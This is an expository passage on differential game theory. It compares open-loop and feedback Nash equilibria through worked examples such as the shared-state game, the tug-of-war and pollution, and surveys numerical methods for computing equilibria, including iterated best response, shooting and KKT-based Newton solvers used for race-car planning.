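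For $T > 1$, the only equilibrium is a saddle point of the potential. Let $T = 2$ and let both players start at 1. In equilibrium, each uses the control −1 and finishes at −1, and $\Phi = 1$. If player 1 alone stays at 1 instead, $\Phi$ rises to 4, and player 1's cost rises by the same amount, from 1.5 to 4.5. If both stay at 1, $\Phi$ falls to −1 and each player's cost falls to 0.5. The equilibrium is a minimum of $\Phi$ when either player moves alone, but a maximum when they move together. If both move ever farther in the same direction, $\Phi$ falls without limit, so minimising it cannot find the equilibrium.

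## What changes when the players can observe the state?

Players who can see the state can choose rules $u_i = \varphi_i(t,x)$ instead of plans. A *feedback Nash equilibrium* is a set of rules, one per player, such that from any time and state, no player can lower its remaining cost by changing only its own rule. Economists often call it a Markov perfect equilibrium.

Requiring this to hold from every time and state rules out threats that no player would carry out. Take the shared-state example with two players and $T = x_0 = 1$. To minimise their total cost, each would work at a steady rate of ⅖, and the state would follow $x = 1 - \tfrac45t$. Suppose each player works at ⅖ while the state is on this path and stops as soon as it leaves. A player who worked less would have to do the rest of the work alone, which costs more, so neither can gain by deviating when play begins at the initial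 state. But once the state has left the path, these rules have both players do nothing, and either would be better off working again, so the rules are not a feedback equilibrium.

Let $V_i(t,x)$ be player $i$'s remaining cost from state $x$ at time $t$ when everyone follows the equilibrium rules. In the next short interval, the player pays a running cost, moves the state, and then faces the remaining cost at the new state. Choosing the best control for that interval leads to the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations*:

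$$-\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial t} = \min_{v\in U_i}\Big[L_i(t,x,v,\varphi_{-i}) + \frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x}\cdot f(t,x,v,\varphi_{-i})\Big], \qquad V_i(T,x) = K_i(x), \qquad i = 1,\dots,N.$$

The bracket is the Hamiltonian with the slope of $V_i$ as the costate, and the minimising $v$ is $\varphi_i(t,x)$. Smooth functions $V_i$ that satisfy all $N$ equations give a feedback equilibrium, provided the rules produce a well-defined path from every starting point. The equations are coupled because player 1's equation contains player 2's rule, which depends on the slope of $V_2$. They are partial differential equations because they must hold at every state, whereas an open-loop equilibrium involves only one path and needs only ordinary differential equations.

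### Moving the state also moves the rivals

The costates show where the two kinds of equilibrium part ways. When the rivals follow rules, a small change in the state changes their controls too, and player $i$ must take this into account:

$$\frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial x} - \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial u_j}\,\frac{\partial\varphi_j}{\partial x}.$$

In the new term, $\partial\varphi_j/\partial x$ is player $j$'s reaction to a change in the state, and $\partial H_i/\partial u_j$ is the effect of that reaction on player $i$. Starr considered the conditions in this form almost useless for computation, because they contain the slopes of rules not yet found. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations avoid this problem by working with the remaining costs.

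The term vanishes in three cases:

- With one controller there are no rivals. The controller's own reaction has no first-order effect, because the control already minimises the Hamiltonian.
- In a two-player zero-sum game $H_1 = -H_2$. Player 2 chooses a control at which $\partial H_2/\partial u_2 = 0$, so $\partial H_1/\partial u_2 = 0$ as well. If the control is at a limit instead, it generally does not respond to a small change in the state.
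- Open-loop players do not react to the state, so $\partial\varphi_j/\partial x = 0$.

In most other games the two equilibria differ. Starr and Ho (1968), in *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, illustrated this with a two-stage game in which each player has two possible controls. The players' costs are 3 and 2 in the only open-loop equilibrium, but 4 each in the feedback equilibrium. With feedback, a player who changes its first move also changes the rival's second move. A deviation can therefore lower a player's cost even if it would not do so against a fixed plan. In this game, such deviations prevent the open-loop outcome from being a feedback equilibrium, although it is better for both players.

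### Why each player does less

The shared-state example has a feedback equilibrium in linear rules. We look for remaining costs of the form $V_i = \tfrac12k(t)x^2$, which give the rules $u_i = -k(t)x$. Putting these into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = (2N-1)k^2, \qquad k(T) = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k(t) = \frac{1}{1+(2N-1)(T-t)}.$$

The open-loop Riccati equation has $N$ in place of $2N-1$. The additional $N-1$ comes from the reactions of the other players. Each player's cost is now

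$$J_i = \frac{x_0^2}{2\big(1+(2N-1)T\big)}.$$

With two players and $T = x_0 = 1$, observing the state raises each player's cost from 1/9 in the open-loop equilibrium to 1/8. Each player's cost would be 1/10 if they minimised their total cost.

Each player does less because the other will make up for part of it. If player 1 puts in an extra unit of effort at the start, the state is closer to zero, so player 2 does less from then on, and only 63% of the extra unit's effect remains at the end of the game. Early effort is therefore less worthwhile, and each player starts at a rate of 0.25 instead of the open-loop rate of 0.33. As the end approaches, the other player has less time to react, so effort becomes more worthwhile and rises to 0.40. The state ends at 0.40, compared with 0.33 in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.20 under joint optimisation.

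The open-loop Riccati formula, here $u_i = -x/(3-2t)$, is not an equilibrium when both players use it as a feedback rule. If both follow it, the state takes the open-loop path and each player's cost is 1/9, or about 0.111. But if player 2 follows it, player 1 can do better by starting at a rate of only 0.22, which lowers player 1's cost to 0.108 and raises player 2's to 0.132.

### When observation helps

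The same incentive can make players better off if they were working too hard. In the tug-of-war, where open-loop players pull at 1 throughout and each pay 1, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations have the solution

$$u_1 = m(t) - k(t)x, \qquad u_2 = -m(t) - k(t)x, \qquad k = \frac{1}{4-3t}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{(4-3t)^{1/3}}.$$

From $x(0) = 0$ the state again stays at zero, but each player's pull starts at only 0.63 and reaches 1 at the end. Each player's cost is 0.79. An early pull gains less than in the open-loop equilibrium because a rival who sees the state move responds by pulling harder, so both players waste less effort.

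Pollution is closer to the shared-state example, because reducing it benefits every player. In the game between two polluting countries, with the same numbers as before ($\kappa = \varphi = 1$, $\alpha = \rho = \tfrac12$), the linear feedback rule is to emit $0.645 - 0.379x$, so each country emits more when the stock is lower. The stock settles at 1.03, compared with 0.80 in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.44 if the countries minimised their total cost.

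The open-loop version of this game reduced to a single optimisation problem because neither country could affect the other's gain from emissions. That no longer holds when each country reacts to the stock.

In the costate equation, the neighbour's reaction has the same effect as raising the discount rate by 0.379, from 0.5 to 0.879. Each country gives less weight to future damage because the neighbour will partly undo any reduction it makes now. If we solve the open-loop game with this higher discount rate, the stock again settles at 1.03. *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* proves a general result of this kind for systems in which doubling the state and all the controls doubles the rate of change of the state. The controls from a feedback equilibrium in linear rules are an open-loop equilibrium of the same game with a constant added to the discount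 rate. This implies that players who deplete a common resource conserve more of it in the open-loop equilibrium than in the feedback equilibrium.

Players who can observe the state still face the more basic conflict between individual and joint interests, which may be invisible at any single stage. Starr and Ho give an example in which two players face the same choice twice. In each round, the only equilibrium costs each player 4. Two other outcomes cost one player nothing and the other 5, so neither is better for both players than the equilibrium. Over two rounds, players who alternated between these two outcomes would each incur a total cost of 5 instead of 8. But the player who incurs the 5 first must trust the other to do the same in the second round, when the other would prefer not to.

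### Credibility and commitment

An open-loop equilibrium is *time consistent*, meaning that the rest of the plans remain an equilibrium as long as play has followed the equilibrium path. If a player could lower its remaining cost by changing its plan at some time $s$, it could have lowered its total cost from the start by planning to make that change at $s$. This is impossible because its original plan was already a best response.

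After a disturbance, the remaining plans may no longer be an equilibrium. Suppose that player 1 in the tug-of-war rests until $t = \tfrac12$ by mistake, while player 2 pulls at 1 as planned. The state is then at −½ instead of 0. If both players then followed their original plans, the state would stay there, and player 2 could reduce its cost by 0.04 by pulling at ⅔ instead of 1. In the open-loop equilibrium that starts from this point, player 1 pulls at 1.25 and player 2 at 0.75.

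*A Note on Open Loop Nash Equilibrium in Linear-State Differential Games* (Grosset, 2014) gives a more striking example. Two players move the state according to $dx/dt = u_1+u_2$ for one unit of time, and each has cost $\int_0^1(\tfrac12u_i^2 - x\,u_i)\,dt$, so effort lowers cost more when the state is higher. From $x = 0$, it is an equilibrium for both to do nothing. The paper's test for this leaves out the product of the state and the control, but we can check the result directly. If player 2 does nothing, player 1's cost is $\tfrac12\int u_1^2\,dt - \tfrac12x(1)^2$, which is never negative, so doing nothing is optimal. If a disturbance then moves the state to 1 at $t = \ln2 \approx 0.69$, doing nothing is no longer even approximately right, because the equilibrium from there is for each player to work at a rate that starts at 1.56 and rises to 2.12.

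A feedback equilibrium does not have this problem, because its rules are best responses from every state. This property, called *subgame perfection* or strong time consistency, is the main argument for feedback equilibria when players can see the state and unexpected disturbances might occur. Even very small disturbances give players who can observe them a reason to prefer rules.

Open-loop and feedback games differ in the information that strategies may use. A player who cannot observe the state can't respond to it, even if the player is free to revise its plan. Both kinds of strategy are full commitments made at the start, since an open-loop player fixes a control for every moment and a feedback player fixes a response to every state. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to conclude that only open-loop players must be able to commit themselves.

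This reply is right about what a strategy is, but the two kinds of equilibrium still differ in how much commitment they require. In a feedback equilibrium, no player ever has a reason to abandon its rule while the others keep theirs. Open-loop players who learn of a disturbance may want to abandon their plans. Their plans therefore need no extra commitment if the state is hidden, but if it is visible, something must hold the players to them, such as a binding contract or equipment that they cannot adjust. Players could also observe the state from time to time and calculate new open-loop plans, but as the shared-state example showed, the resulting rules need not be an equilibrium among players who anticipate them.

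### Games with only one kind of equilibrium

A game can have an open-loop equilibrium but no feedback equilibrium, or the reverse. *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Sun and Yong, 2018) gives an example of each. In the paper's games, which include random noise, an open-loop plan may depend on past noise but does not respond to a change in the other player's plan. A feedback rule is a multiple of the current state plus a term independent of the state.

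In the first example, both players want the expected value of $X(1)^2$ to be as small as possible, and

$$dX = (u_1+u_2)\,dt + (u_1-u_2)\,dW,$$

where $dW$ is a random shock with mean zero. If the players push equally hard, the noise cancels, and they can plan to finish exactly at zero. No lower cost is possible, so this is an open-loop equilibrium. There are infinitely many such equilibria, because the players can do the work quickly or slowly.

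No pair of rules based on the state is an equilibrium here. Whatever rule player 2 uses, player 1's best control at each moment is $u_1 = u_2 - x$, which pushes toward zero harder than player 2 by the amount $x$. Player 2's best control is likewise $u_2 = u_1 - x$. Both equations can hold only if the state is zero. Sun and Yong also limit the strength of the rules, so no rule can bring every initial state exactly to zero in the time available.

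In the second example, player 1 moves the state and player 2 can only make it noisy:

$$dX = u_1\,dt + u_2\,dW.$$

Player 1 wants to finish near zero with little effort. Player 2 wants the state to be far from zero, both along the way and at the end, but also wants to limit effort. If player 1's plan is fixed, all the noise that player 2 adds remains until the end. A steady noise level $b$ adds $b^2$ to player 2's cost through effort, but subtracts $b^2$ through the final state and another $\tfrac12b^2$ along the way. Player 2 therefore always does better with a larger $b$, so no best response exists and there is no open-loop equilibrium. But there is a feedback equilibrium, in which player 1 uses $u_1 = -x/(2-t)$ and player 2 does nothing. Player 1 pushes the state back after every shock, so player 2's gain from the remaining noise never exceeds the effort cost of adding it.

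In zero-sum games, however, Sun and Yong find that open-loop and closed-loop equilibria lead to the same play if both exist, as the vanishing costate term suggests.

### Small changes in cost, large changes in rules

Even when we can find a feedback equilibrium, it may be very sensitive to the costs. Bressan shows that if the state has more than one component, the system of Hamilton–Jacobi equations for two players is generically *ill-posed*, because its solution does not depend continuously on the terminal costs. Bressan and Shen reported this problem earlier in *Semi-cooperative Strategies for Differential Games* (2004), and Bressan notes in *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* that it also occurs in various games with a one-dimensional state.

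We can see how this happens in the two simple examples. When $dx/dt = u_1+u_2$ and each player's running cost is $\tfrac12u_i^2$, let $p_i = \partial V_i/\partial x$ be player $i$'s price for the state. Differentiating the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations in $x$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\begin{pmatrix}p_1\\ p_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}p_1+p_2 & p_1\\ p_2 & p_1+p_2\end{pmatrix}\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\begin{pmatrix}p_1\\ p_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

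The eigenvalues of the matrix are $p_1+p_2\pm\sqrt{p_1p_2}$. If the players want to move the state in the same direction, as in the shared-state example away from zero, both eigenvalues are real. The system is then *hyperbolic*, meaning that small oscillations in the terminal costs travel through the solution as waves.

In the tug-of-war, the players want to move the state in opposite directions. The prices have opposite signs near $x = 0$, and the eigenvalues are complex. As we solve backward from the end, a ripple proportional to $\cos(\omega x)$ grows exponentially at a rate of about $\omega m(t)$. Over the whole game, it grows by a factor of about $e^{0.76\,\omega}$, or about $10^{33}$ for $\omega = 100$, so the estimate breaks down long before we reach the start of the game. Finer ripples grow even faster, and no limit on their height makes them all harmless. The cost of 0.79 in the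 tug-of-war therefore depends on the terminal costs being exactly quadratic.

The open-loop equilibrium is much less sensitive. Adding a ripple with $\omega = 100$ and a height of $10^{-10}$ to a terminal cost changes the cost's slope by at most $10^{-8}$, and the equilibrium controls change by about the same amount.

Bressan and Shen constructed special solutions by adding noise to the state, which smooths out fine ripples, and letting the noise shrink to zero. The controls in these solutions switch very rapidly, and the solutions also appear to be unstable. *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* reports that feedback equilibria mostly do not survive small changes in the game on a finite horizon, but proves some positive results for infinite horizons. Bressan observes that researchers have mainly studied feedback solutions for linear dynamics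 and quadratic costs because of this instability.

### When plans can stand in for rules

Open-loop equilibria are usually easier to find and more stable than feedback equilibria, so it is useful to know when an open-loop equilibrium is also a feedback equilibrium. A simple test is whether the same plans are an equilibrium from every initial state. If so, each plan is a feedback rule that ignores the state. A player whose rivals ignore the state faces a single-controller problem, in which observing the state brings no advantage. The plans are therefore also a feedback equilibrium, though the game may have others.

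The game between workers and capitalists passes this test, because the time at which both sides switch does not depend on how rich the economy is at the start. More generally, Dockner and colleagues say that the open-loop controls are independent of the initial state in state-separable games, which they define by conditions on the Hamiltonians alone. This independence also requires the terminal costs to be linear in the state, or absent. The shared-state example meets their conditions on the Hamiltonians, but its terminal cost is quadratic, so the controls depend on $x_0$ and the two equilibria differ.

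Grosset extends the result for games that are linear in the state to games where a player's running cost can also include the state multiplied by the other player's control. In his earlier example, replacing the term $-x\,u_i$ in each player's cost with $-x\,u_j$, where $j$ is the other player, makes doing nothing an equilibrium from every state. If the other player does nothing, the new term is zero in every state, so a player's own effort only adds to their cost.

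Jennifer Reinganum found another class, in which the costs are exponential in the state. Josa-Fombellida and Rincón-Zapatero, in *Stochastic differential games for which the open-loop equilibrium is subgame perfect*, describe her result and later extensions. In a general version,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(t,u_1,\dots,u_N), \qquad J_i = s_i\,e^{a_i\cdot x(T)} + \int_0^T \ell_i(t,u_1,\dots,u_N)\,e^{a_i\cdot x}\,dt.$$

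Moving the initial state by $\Delta$ moves the whole path by $\Delta$, which multiplies player $i$'s cost by $e^{a_i\cdot\Delta}$ whatever plans the players choose. Each player therefore ranks its own plans as before, and the equilibrium plans don't change. The game between workers and capitalists also has this form if we take the logarithm of capital as the state.

Josa-Fombellida and Rincón-Zapatero show that players do not always need to observe the state, even when it is subject to random shocks. For example, the exponential game still has an open-loop equilibrium that is subgame perfect if each component of the state receives separate shocks whose size depends on time and the controls. A shock moves all possible future paths by the same amount and so multiplies the remaining cost of every plan by the same factor. Their general theorem requires a concavity condition and a solution to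 a system of ordinary differential equations.

In a model by Chaim Fershtman, the state is the probability that some event, such as the discovery of a new product, has already happened. The players' efforts affect the chance that it happens next, and they matter only if it has not happened yet. The probability that it has not happened therefore multiplies everything the players can still influence, so their best plans do not depend on that probability.

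### Many small players

If players each have little influence on the state, they also have little influence on the other players' reactions, so we might expect the two kinds of equilibrium to be close. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied this idea in 1988 for dynamic games with many players.

Suppose that the players in the shared-state example affect the state only through their average effort:

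$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^Nu_j, \qquad J_i = \tfrac12x(T)^2 + \tfrac12\int_0^Tu_i^2\,dt.$$

With $T = x_0 = 1$, each player's cost is $\frac{N^2+1}{2(N+1)^2}$ in the open-loop equilibrium and $\frac{N^2}{2(N^2+2N-1)}$ in the feedback equilibrium, by the same calculations as before. The table compares these costs with those in the original example, where the players' efforts add up.

| | Joint optimisation | Open-loop | Feedback |
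|---|---|---|---|
| **Average effort, $N=2$** | 0.25 | 0.2778 | 0.2857 |
| **Average effort, $N=10$** | 0.25 | 0.4174 | 0.4202 |
| **Average effort, $N=100$** | 0.25 | 0.49020 | 0.49024 |
| **Total effort, $N=2$** | 0.1 | 0.1111 | 0.125 |
| **Total effort, $N=10$** | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| **Total effort, $N=100$** | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |

When only the average matters, the gap between the two equilibria falls from 0.0079 with two players to 0.00005 with a hundred, and is about $1/(2N^2)$ for large $N$. But the cost in both equilibria approaches ½ as $N$ grows, twice what the players could achieve together, because a player with very little influence has almost no reason to work.

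Without the factor $1/N$, each player's influence on the state does not shrink as players are added. The ratio of the feedback cost to the open-loop cost is then $(N+1)^2/(4N)$, which is 1.1 with two players, 3 with ten and 25.5 with a hundred. Adding players therefore brings the two equilibria closer together only if it also reduces each player's influence.

The ratio of feedback to open-loop cost does not always grow without limit. *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (Başar and Zhu, 2011) studies an infinite-horizon game in which the efforts also add up, but the state incurs a running cost instead of only a terminal one. If the state would stay constant without control and the players are identical, the ratio of open-loop to feedback cost approaches $\sqrt2/2 \approx 0.71$ as $N$ grows, so the feedback cost is at most about 41% higher. Waiting for others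 raises a player's cost in this game, because the running cost keeps accumulating. With cost $\int_0^\infty(x^2+u_i^2)\,dt$, open-loop players bring the state down at a rate of $\sqrt N$, and feedback players do so at about $\sqrt{N/2}$.

Başar and Zhu say that open-loop play has a lower cost than feedback play only with three or more players, but this claim relies on an approximation for large $N$. Their exact formulas give a ratio of open-loop to feedback cost of 0.92 with two players. For players who differ, the paper gives an upper bound of $\sqrt2$ on this ratio. The bound is loose, because the paper also assumes that no player dominates, which is enough to keep the ratio close to 0.71.

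Even when each player has little influence, open-loop and feedback paths can be far apart if the others react strongly to small deviations. For example, if players stop as soon as the state leaves a given path, even a tiny deviation by one player changes everyone else's control. Cirant and colleagues bound the distance between open-loop and feedback paths by assuming smooth costs, monotonicity and random noise, which rule out such extreme reactions.

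The players do not all have to interact with one another. Suppose each player has equally strong links to $d$ others and none to the rest, and the interaction costs are convex and depend on the distance between linked players. Cirant and colleagues then bound the squared distance between the two sets of paths, summed over all players, by a constant times $N/d^2$, provided that $N/d^2$ is small enough. Each player must therefore have many more than $\sqrt N$ links, which means many more than 100 when there are 10,000 players. Cirant and colleagues do not claim that this condition is the best possible.

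These bounds are useful in the theory of mean-field games. Proofs that feedback equilibria converge as the number of players grows usually rely on the *master equation*, a partial differential equation in infinitely many dimensions that describes how a player's remaining cost depends on the distribution of the other players. Cirant and colleagues can instead prove convergence for open-loop equilibria, or for equilibria in which players observe only their own positions, and use the bounds to extend the result to feedback equilibria.

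## How are open-loop equilibria computed in practice?

Most games have no explicit solution, so applications rely on numerical methods. According to *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026), most work on solving games with shared constraints is about finding open-loop equilibria. Some methods solve for one player at a time and others for all players together.

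### One player at a time

The definition of an equilibrium suggests a simple procedure, which Starr called "cycling" and engineers now call iterated best response:

1. Guess a plan for every player except player 1.
2. Compute player 1's best response to these plans, then player 2's best response to the latest plans, and so on through all the players.
3. Repeat step 2 until a whole round leaves every plan unchanged.

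If the procedure stops, the plans are best responses to one another and therefore form an equilibrium. Each computation is an ordinary optimal control problem, so existing software can solve it.

But the procedure may never stop. In the doubling example, where each player wants to finish at twice the other's position, let both start at 1, and let player 1 begin by expecting player 2 to stay there. The final positions that they choose in turn are:

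| | $T = ½$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Player 2 | 1.56 | 2.56 |
| Player 1 | 1.70 | 3.74 |
| Player 2 | 1.80 | 5.32 |
| **Equilibrium, both players** | 2 | −1 |

Each response reduces the remaining distance to the equilibrium by a third when $T = ½$, but increases it by a third when $T = 2$. In the second case, the plans diverge to the right even though the game has exactly one equilibrium, and a better first guess only delays the divergence.

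When players' interests conflict, the plans can cycle instead. Suppose $T = 1$ and player 2 wants to finish at *minus* twice player 1's position. In the only equilibrium, player 1 finishes at ½ and player 2 at 0. But if player 1 initially expects player 2 to finish at 1, player 1's choice alternates between 1.5 and −0.5 forever. The usual remedy is *damping*, in which each player moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the old plan to the best response. With $\alpha = ½$, the distance to the equilibrium in this game halves, on average, in each round. Damping does not help in the doubling example with $T = 2$, because a smaller step still leads away from the equilibrium.

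Whether players respond in turn or all at once can also affect convergence. In the shared-state example with ten players and $T = x_0 = 1$, suppose everyone starts with a zero plan. If all ten respond at once, they overshoot to a final state of −4, and their next responses send it to 18.5. If they take turns, the procedure converges, because each response lowers the game's potential.

Starr saw "little reason to hope" that iterating best responses would converge in general. Convergence is guaranteed if the best-response map is a contraction, but this is hard to test because each evaluation of the map requires solving $N$ control problems. He added that the order of the players may matter, and that progress may be slow near the equilibrium, where a player's cost is sensitive to changes in the others' plans but barely sensitive to changes in the player's own.

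*CorleoneGame* (Sager, Plate and colleagues, 2026) used cycling, with damping where needed, on 25 games from biology with 2 to 10 players. All 25 computations met the tolerances, but a game was included in the collection only if it had such a computation, so this result doesn't show how often the method succeeds. The method took 2 to 41 rounds with 10 time intervals, and another 1 to 35 with 40 intervals. The number of rounds had little to do with the size of the game. With 10 intervals, a game in which a tree schedules the defence of its leaves and an insect schedules the hatching of its eggs took 40 rounds, while a game between ten microbial strains, with 21 state variables, took 3.

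On the fine grid, the median time to solve one control problem ranged from 0.16 seconds in the easiest game to 76 seconds in the hardest, a two-player model of a circadian clock. Each round requires solving two such problems per player, one to update the plan and one to check it, so the six fine-grid rounds of the circadian clock game take about half an hour in total.

### Shooting

We can also solve the boundary value problem directly by *shooting*. The initial state is known, and each player's final costates must equal $\nabla K_i(x(T))$. We guess every player's initial costates, integrate the state and costates forward to $T$, and compute the mismatch in the final costates. Newton's method then corrects the guess using this mismatch and its derivative with respect to the guess.

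In the doubling example the costates are constant, and if both players start at 1 we need to guess only one number, their common control $u$. Both players then finish at $1+Tu$. The required control is $2z(T)-y(T)$, which is also $1+Tu$, so the mismatch is

$$u - (1+Tu) = (1-T)u - 1.$$

The mismatch is linear in $u$, so Newton's method finds its zero in one step from any guess. It gives $u = 2$ for $T = ½$ and $u = -1$ for $T = 2$, where cycling failed. At $T = 1$ the mismatch is −1 for every guess, so no equilibrium exists.

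Shooting fails when small errors in the guess grow too fast. In Starr's two apartments, an error in the initial costates can grow by a factor of more than ten billion in one unit of time. *Multiple shooting* avoids this by cutting the horizon into short segments, guessing the values at the start of each, and requiring the segments to join up. *Collocation* programs, such as Matlab's bvp4c, guess the whole path and then adjust all of it at once.

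Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2026), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, describe bvp4c as often unstable on infinite-horizon games, which take a long time to settle. They test their method on a lake that several agents pollute with phosphorus, some of which sinks into the mud and later returns to the water. They first calculate the steady states where the game could settle and use one as the final condition. They then replace time with $\tau = 1-e^{-\lambda t}$ for a small $\lambda$, which maps the infinite horizon to the interval from 0 to 1 and shortens the slow approach to the steady state. With this change, bvp4c solved the lake game.

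If there are several steady states, the equations may have several solutions. Cai and colleagues choose the one with the highest welfare, though the definition of an equilibrium doesn't rule out the others. They also assume that all agents behave alike and that the Hamiltonian conditions are sufficient. Sufficiency is far from guaranteed when the dynamics are this nonlinear.

### All the players' conditions at once

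The fastest solvers divide the horizon into steps and hold each control constant during a step. The dynamics become equations of the form $x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k)$, and each player faces an optimisation problem with finitely many variables. Its first-order conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions, are a discrete version of Pontryagin's, with the costates as multipliers on the dynamics. The solver puts all the players' conditions into one system, $R(w) = 0$, where $w$ contains the states, controls and multipliers. Newton's method repeatedly solves

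$$\nabla R(w)\,\Delta w = -R(w)$$

and adds $\Delta w$ to $w$. In a linear-quadratic game without limits on the controls, one step is enough. In other games, the method needs a good initial guess.

A program can shrink this system by calculating the states from the controls instead of treating them as unknowns, but the smaller system usually takes more work to solve. If the states remain unknowns, each equation involves only neighbouring time steps, so most entries of $\nabla R$ are zero. In *PDO-Split*, Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) say that the larger system is generally more robust and converges faster.

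A limit on a control adds an inequality. If $u_i \le c$, player $i$ has another multiplier $\mu_i$, with

$$\mu_i \ge 0, \qquad c - u_i \ge 0, \qquad \mu_i\,(c-u_i) = 0.$$

Either the control is below its limit and $\mu_i$ is zero, or the control is at its limit and $\mu_i$ measures how much the player's cost would fall if the limit were slightly higher. A system with such conditions is a *complementarity problem*. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) describes the program PATH as the de facto standard for these problems but as too slow for real-time control. If the dynamics and constraints are linear and the costs quadratic, the system is linear apart from the complementarity conditions. Prasad and Reddy solve this simpler problem for potential games in which the controls that enter the constraints do not affect the dynamics.

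*Active-set* methods start with a guess about which limits the players will reach, then revise it. *Interior-point* methods replace the zero in the last condition with a small positive number $\tau$ and gradually shrink $\tau$. The doubling example with $T = 1$ and both players starting at 1 has no equilibrium unless the controls are limited. With the limit $u_i \le c$, the conditions give $\mu_i = 1$, so $u_i = c - \tau$. As $\tau$ shrinks, this approaches the equilibrium $u_i = c$ for both players.

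Collision constraints enter in the same way. In *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, Zhang and Tsiotras (2026) cover each car with two circles and require circles on different cars to stay apart. This adds four inequalities for each pair of cars at each step. Over 20 steps, a game with two cars has 240 variables and 240 constraints, while one with eight cars has 960 variables and 2,880 constraints.

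### Constraints that several players share

A collision constraint belongs to both cars, and this can create a continuum of equilibria. In the example of two farms that share a water tank, with costs $(a_1-1)^2$ and $(a_2-½)^2$, every division that gives farm 1 at least half the water is an equilibrium. The optimality conditions show why:

$$2(a_1-1)+\mu_1 = 0, \qquad 2(a_2-½)+\mu_2 = 0, \qquad a_1+a_2 = 1.$$

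These are three equations in four unknowns, because each farm has a separate multiplier for the same constraint.

Cycling stops at the first equilibrium it reaches. If farm 1 moves first and expects farm 2 to take nothing, it takes the whole tank. If farm 2 moves first and expects farm 1 to take nothing, each farm takes half. The plans can also drift from one equilibrium to another. Sager and colleagues saw this in a game between two kinds of mitochondrial DNA, where both players had to return the cell almost exactly to its initial state. Loosening this requirement stopped the drift. In Newton's method, the two copies of the constraint give $\nabla R$ identical rows, so the equation for $\Delta w$ has no unique solution.

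Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, follow a common practice and give all the players the same multiplier, which yields a *variational equilibrium*. For the farms, $\mu_1 = \mu_2$ gives $a_1 = ¾$ and $a_2 = ¼$. Equal multipliers make the computation easier, but the equilibrium they select depends on the units of each player's cost. If we multiply farm 1's cost by three, every equilibrium remains an equilibrium, but the one with equal multipliers moves to $a_1 = ⅞$. Anyone who uses the variational equilibrium as a prediction needs a reason to compare the farms' costs in the chosen units.

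### Race cars in a fraction of a second

Zhang and Tsiotras tested their solvers on miniature race cars, which need new plans several times a second. The inertia-corrected solver computed plans for four cars, typically in under 130 milliseconds. The interior-point solver of *Constrained Potential Surgery* took an average of 120 milliseconds for six cars, and PDO-Split took under 200 milliseconds for eight. In each experiment, one program computed the plans for all the cars, so they all followed the same equilibrium.

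These solvers are sensitive to the initial guess. The six-car planner runs two computations in parallel, one starting from zero controls and the other from a simulated drive that ignores obstacles. Starting from the previous plan, which is common with a single controller, can leave a car trying to pass between two rivals when it should go around them.

PDO-Split saves time on the linear system for $\Delta w$. Zhang and colleagues split $\nabla R$ into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $A$, which represents the conflict between players and is zero in a potential game. They then repeatedly solve

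$$S\,\Delta w^{\text{new}} = -R - A\,\Delta w^{\text{old}}.$$

Each repetition takes little computation because the program has to factorise $S$ only once. The repetitions converge if every eigenvalue of $S^{-1}A$ has absolute value below 1. In the game where player 2 wants to finish at minus twice player 1's position, the largest absolute value is $2T/(1+T)$, so the method converges only for $T < 1$.

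Zhang and colleagues' measure of this quantity averaged about $4\times10^{-8}$ in highway merging and $2\times10^{-4}$ in racing, which makes both almost exact potential games. For example, in the merging game of *Constrained Potential Surgery*, each car's cost rewards being ahead of the others, but its plan changes only its own position. The other cars' positions are constants in its problem, so rewarding it for being ahead amounts to rewarding it for going fast. If the cars also share their collision multipliers, they satisfy the conditions for minimising the sum of their own costs without colliding. Run times for such games are therefore weak evidence about run times for games with stronger conflict.

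### Checking a candidate

The natural way to check plans computed by any method is to solve each player's problem again with the other players' plans fixed, and record how much that player could reduce their cost. The plans form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, with $\varepsilon$ equal to the largest of these reductions. Sager and colleagues scale the costs to comparable sizes and accept plans if no player can reduce their scaled cost by more than 0.00002.

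The check has to come after all the updates, because each player responded to plans that others may since have changed. After two rounds of cycling in the doubling example with $T = ½$, player 2 has just responded and cannot lower its cost, but player 1 could still lower its cost by 0.041.

Plans are not guaranteed to be close to an equilibrium just because each player could reduce its cost only slightly by changing its own plan. With $T = 0.9$, both players finish at 10 in equilibrium, and each has a cost of 95. If both finish at 9, each has a cost of 76 and could reduce it by only 0.003 by changing its own plan. A program with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept these plans as an equilibrium.

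The check can also miss a deviation that would lower a player's cost, because the program that looks for deviations may not find it. In the game where two players push a shared state away from zero, a program that starts from zero controls and follows the slope of the cost finds no improvement, although any steady push would lower the cost. Sager and colleagues search from a single starting point for each player, so they could miss a better plan far from the one they are checking.

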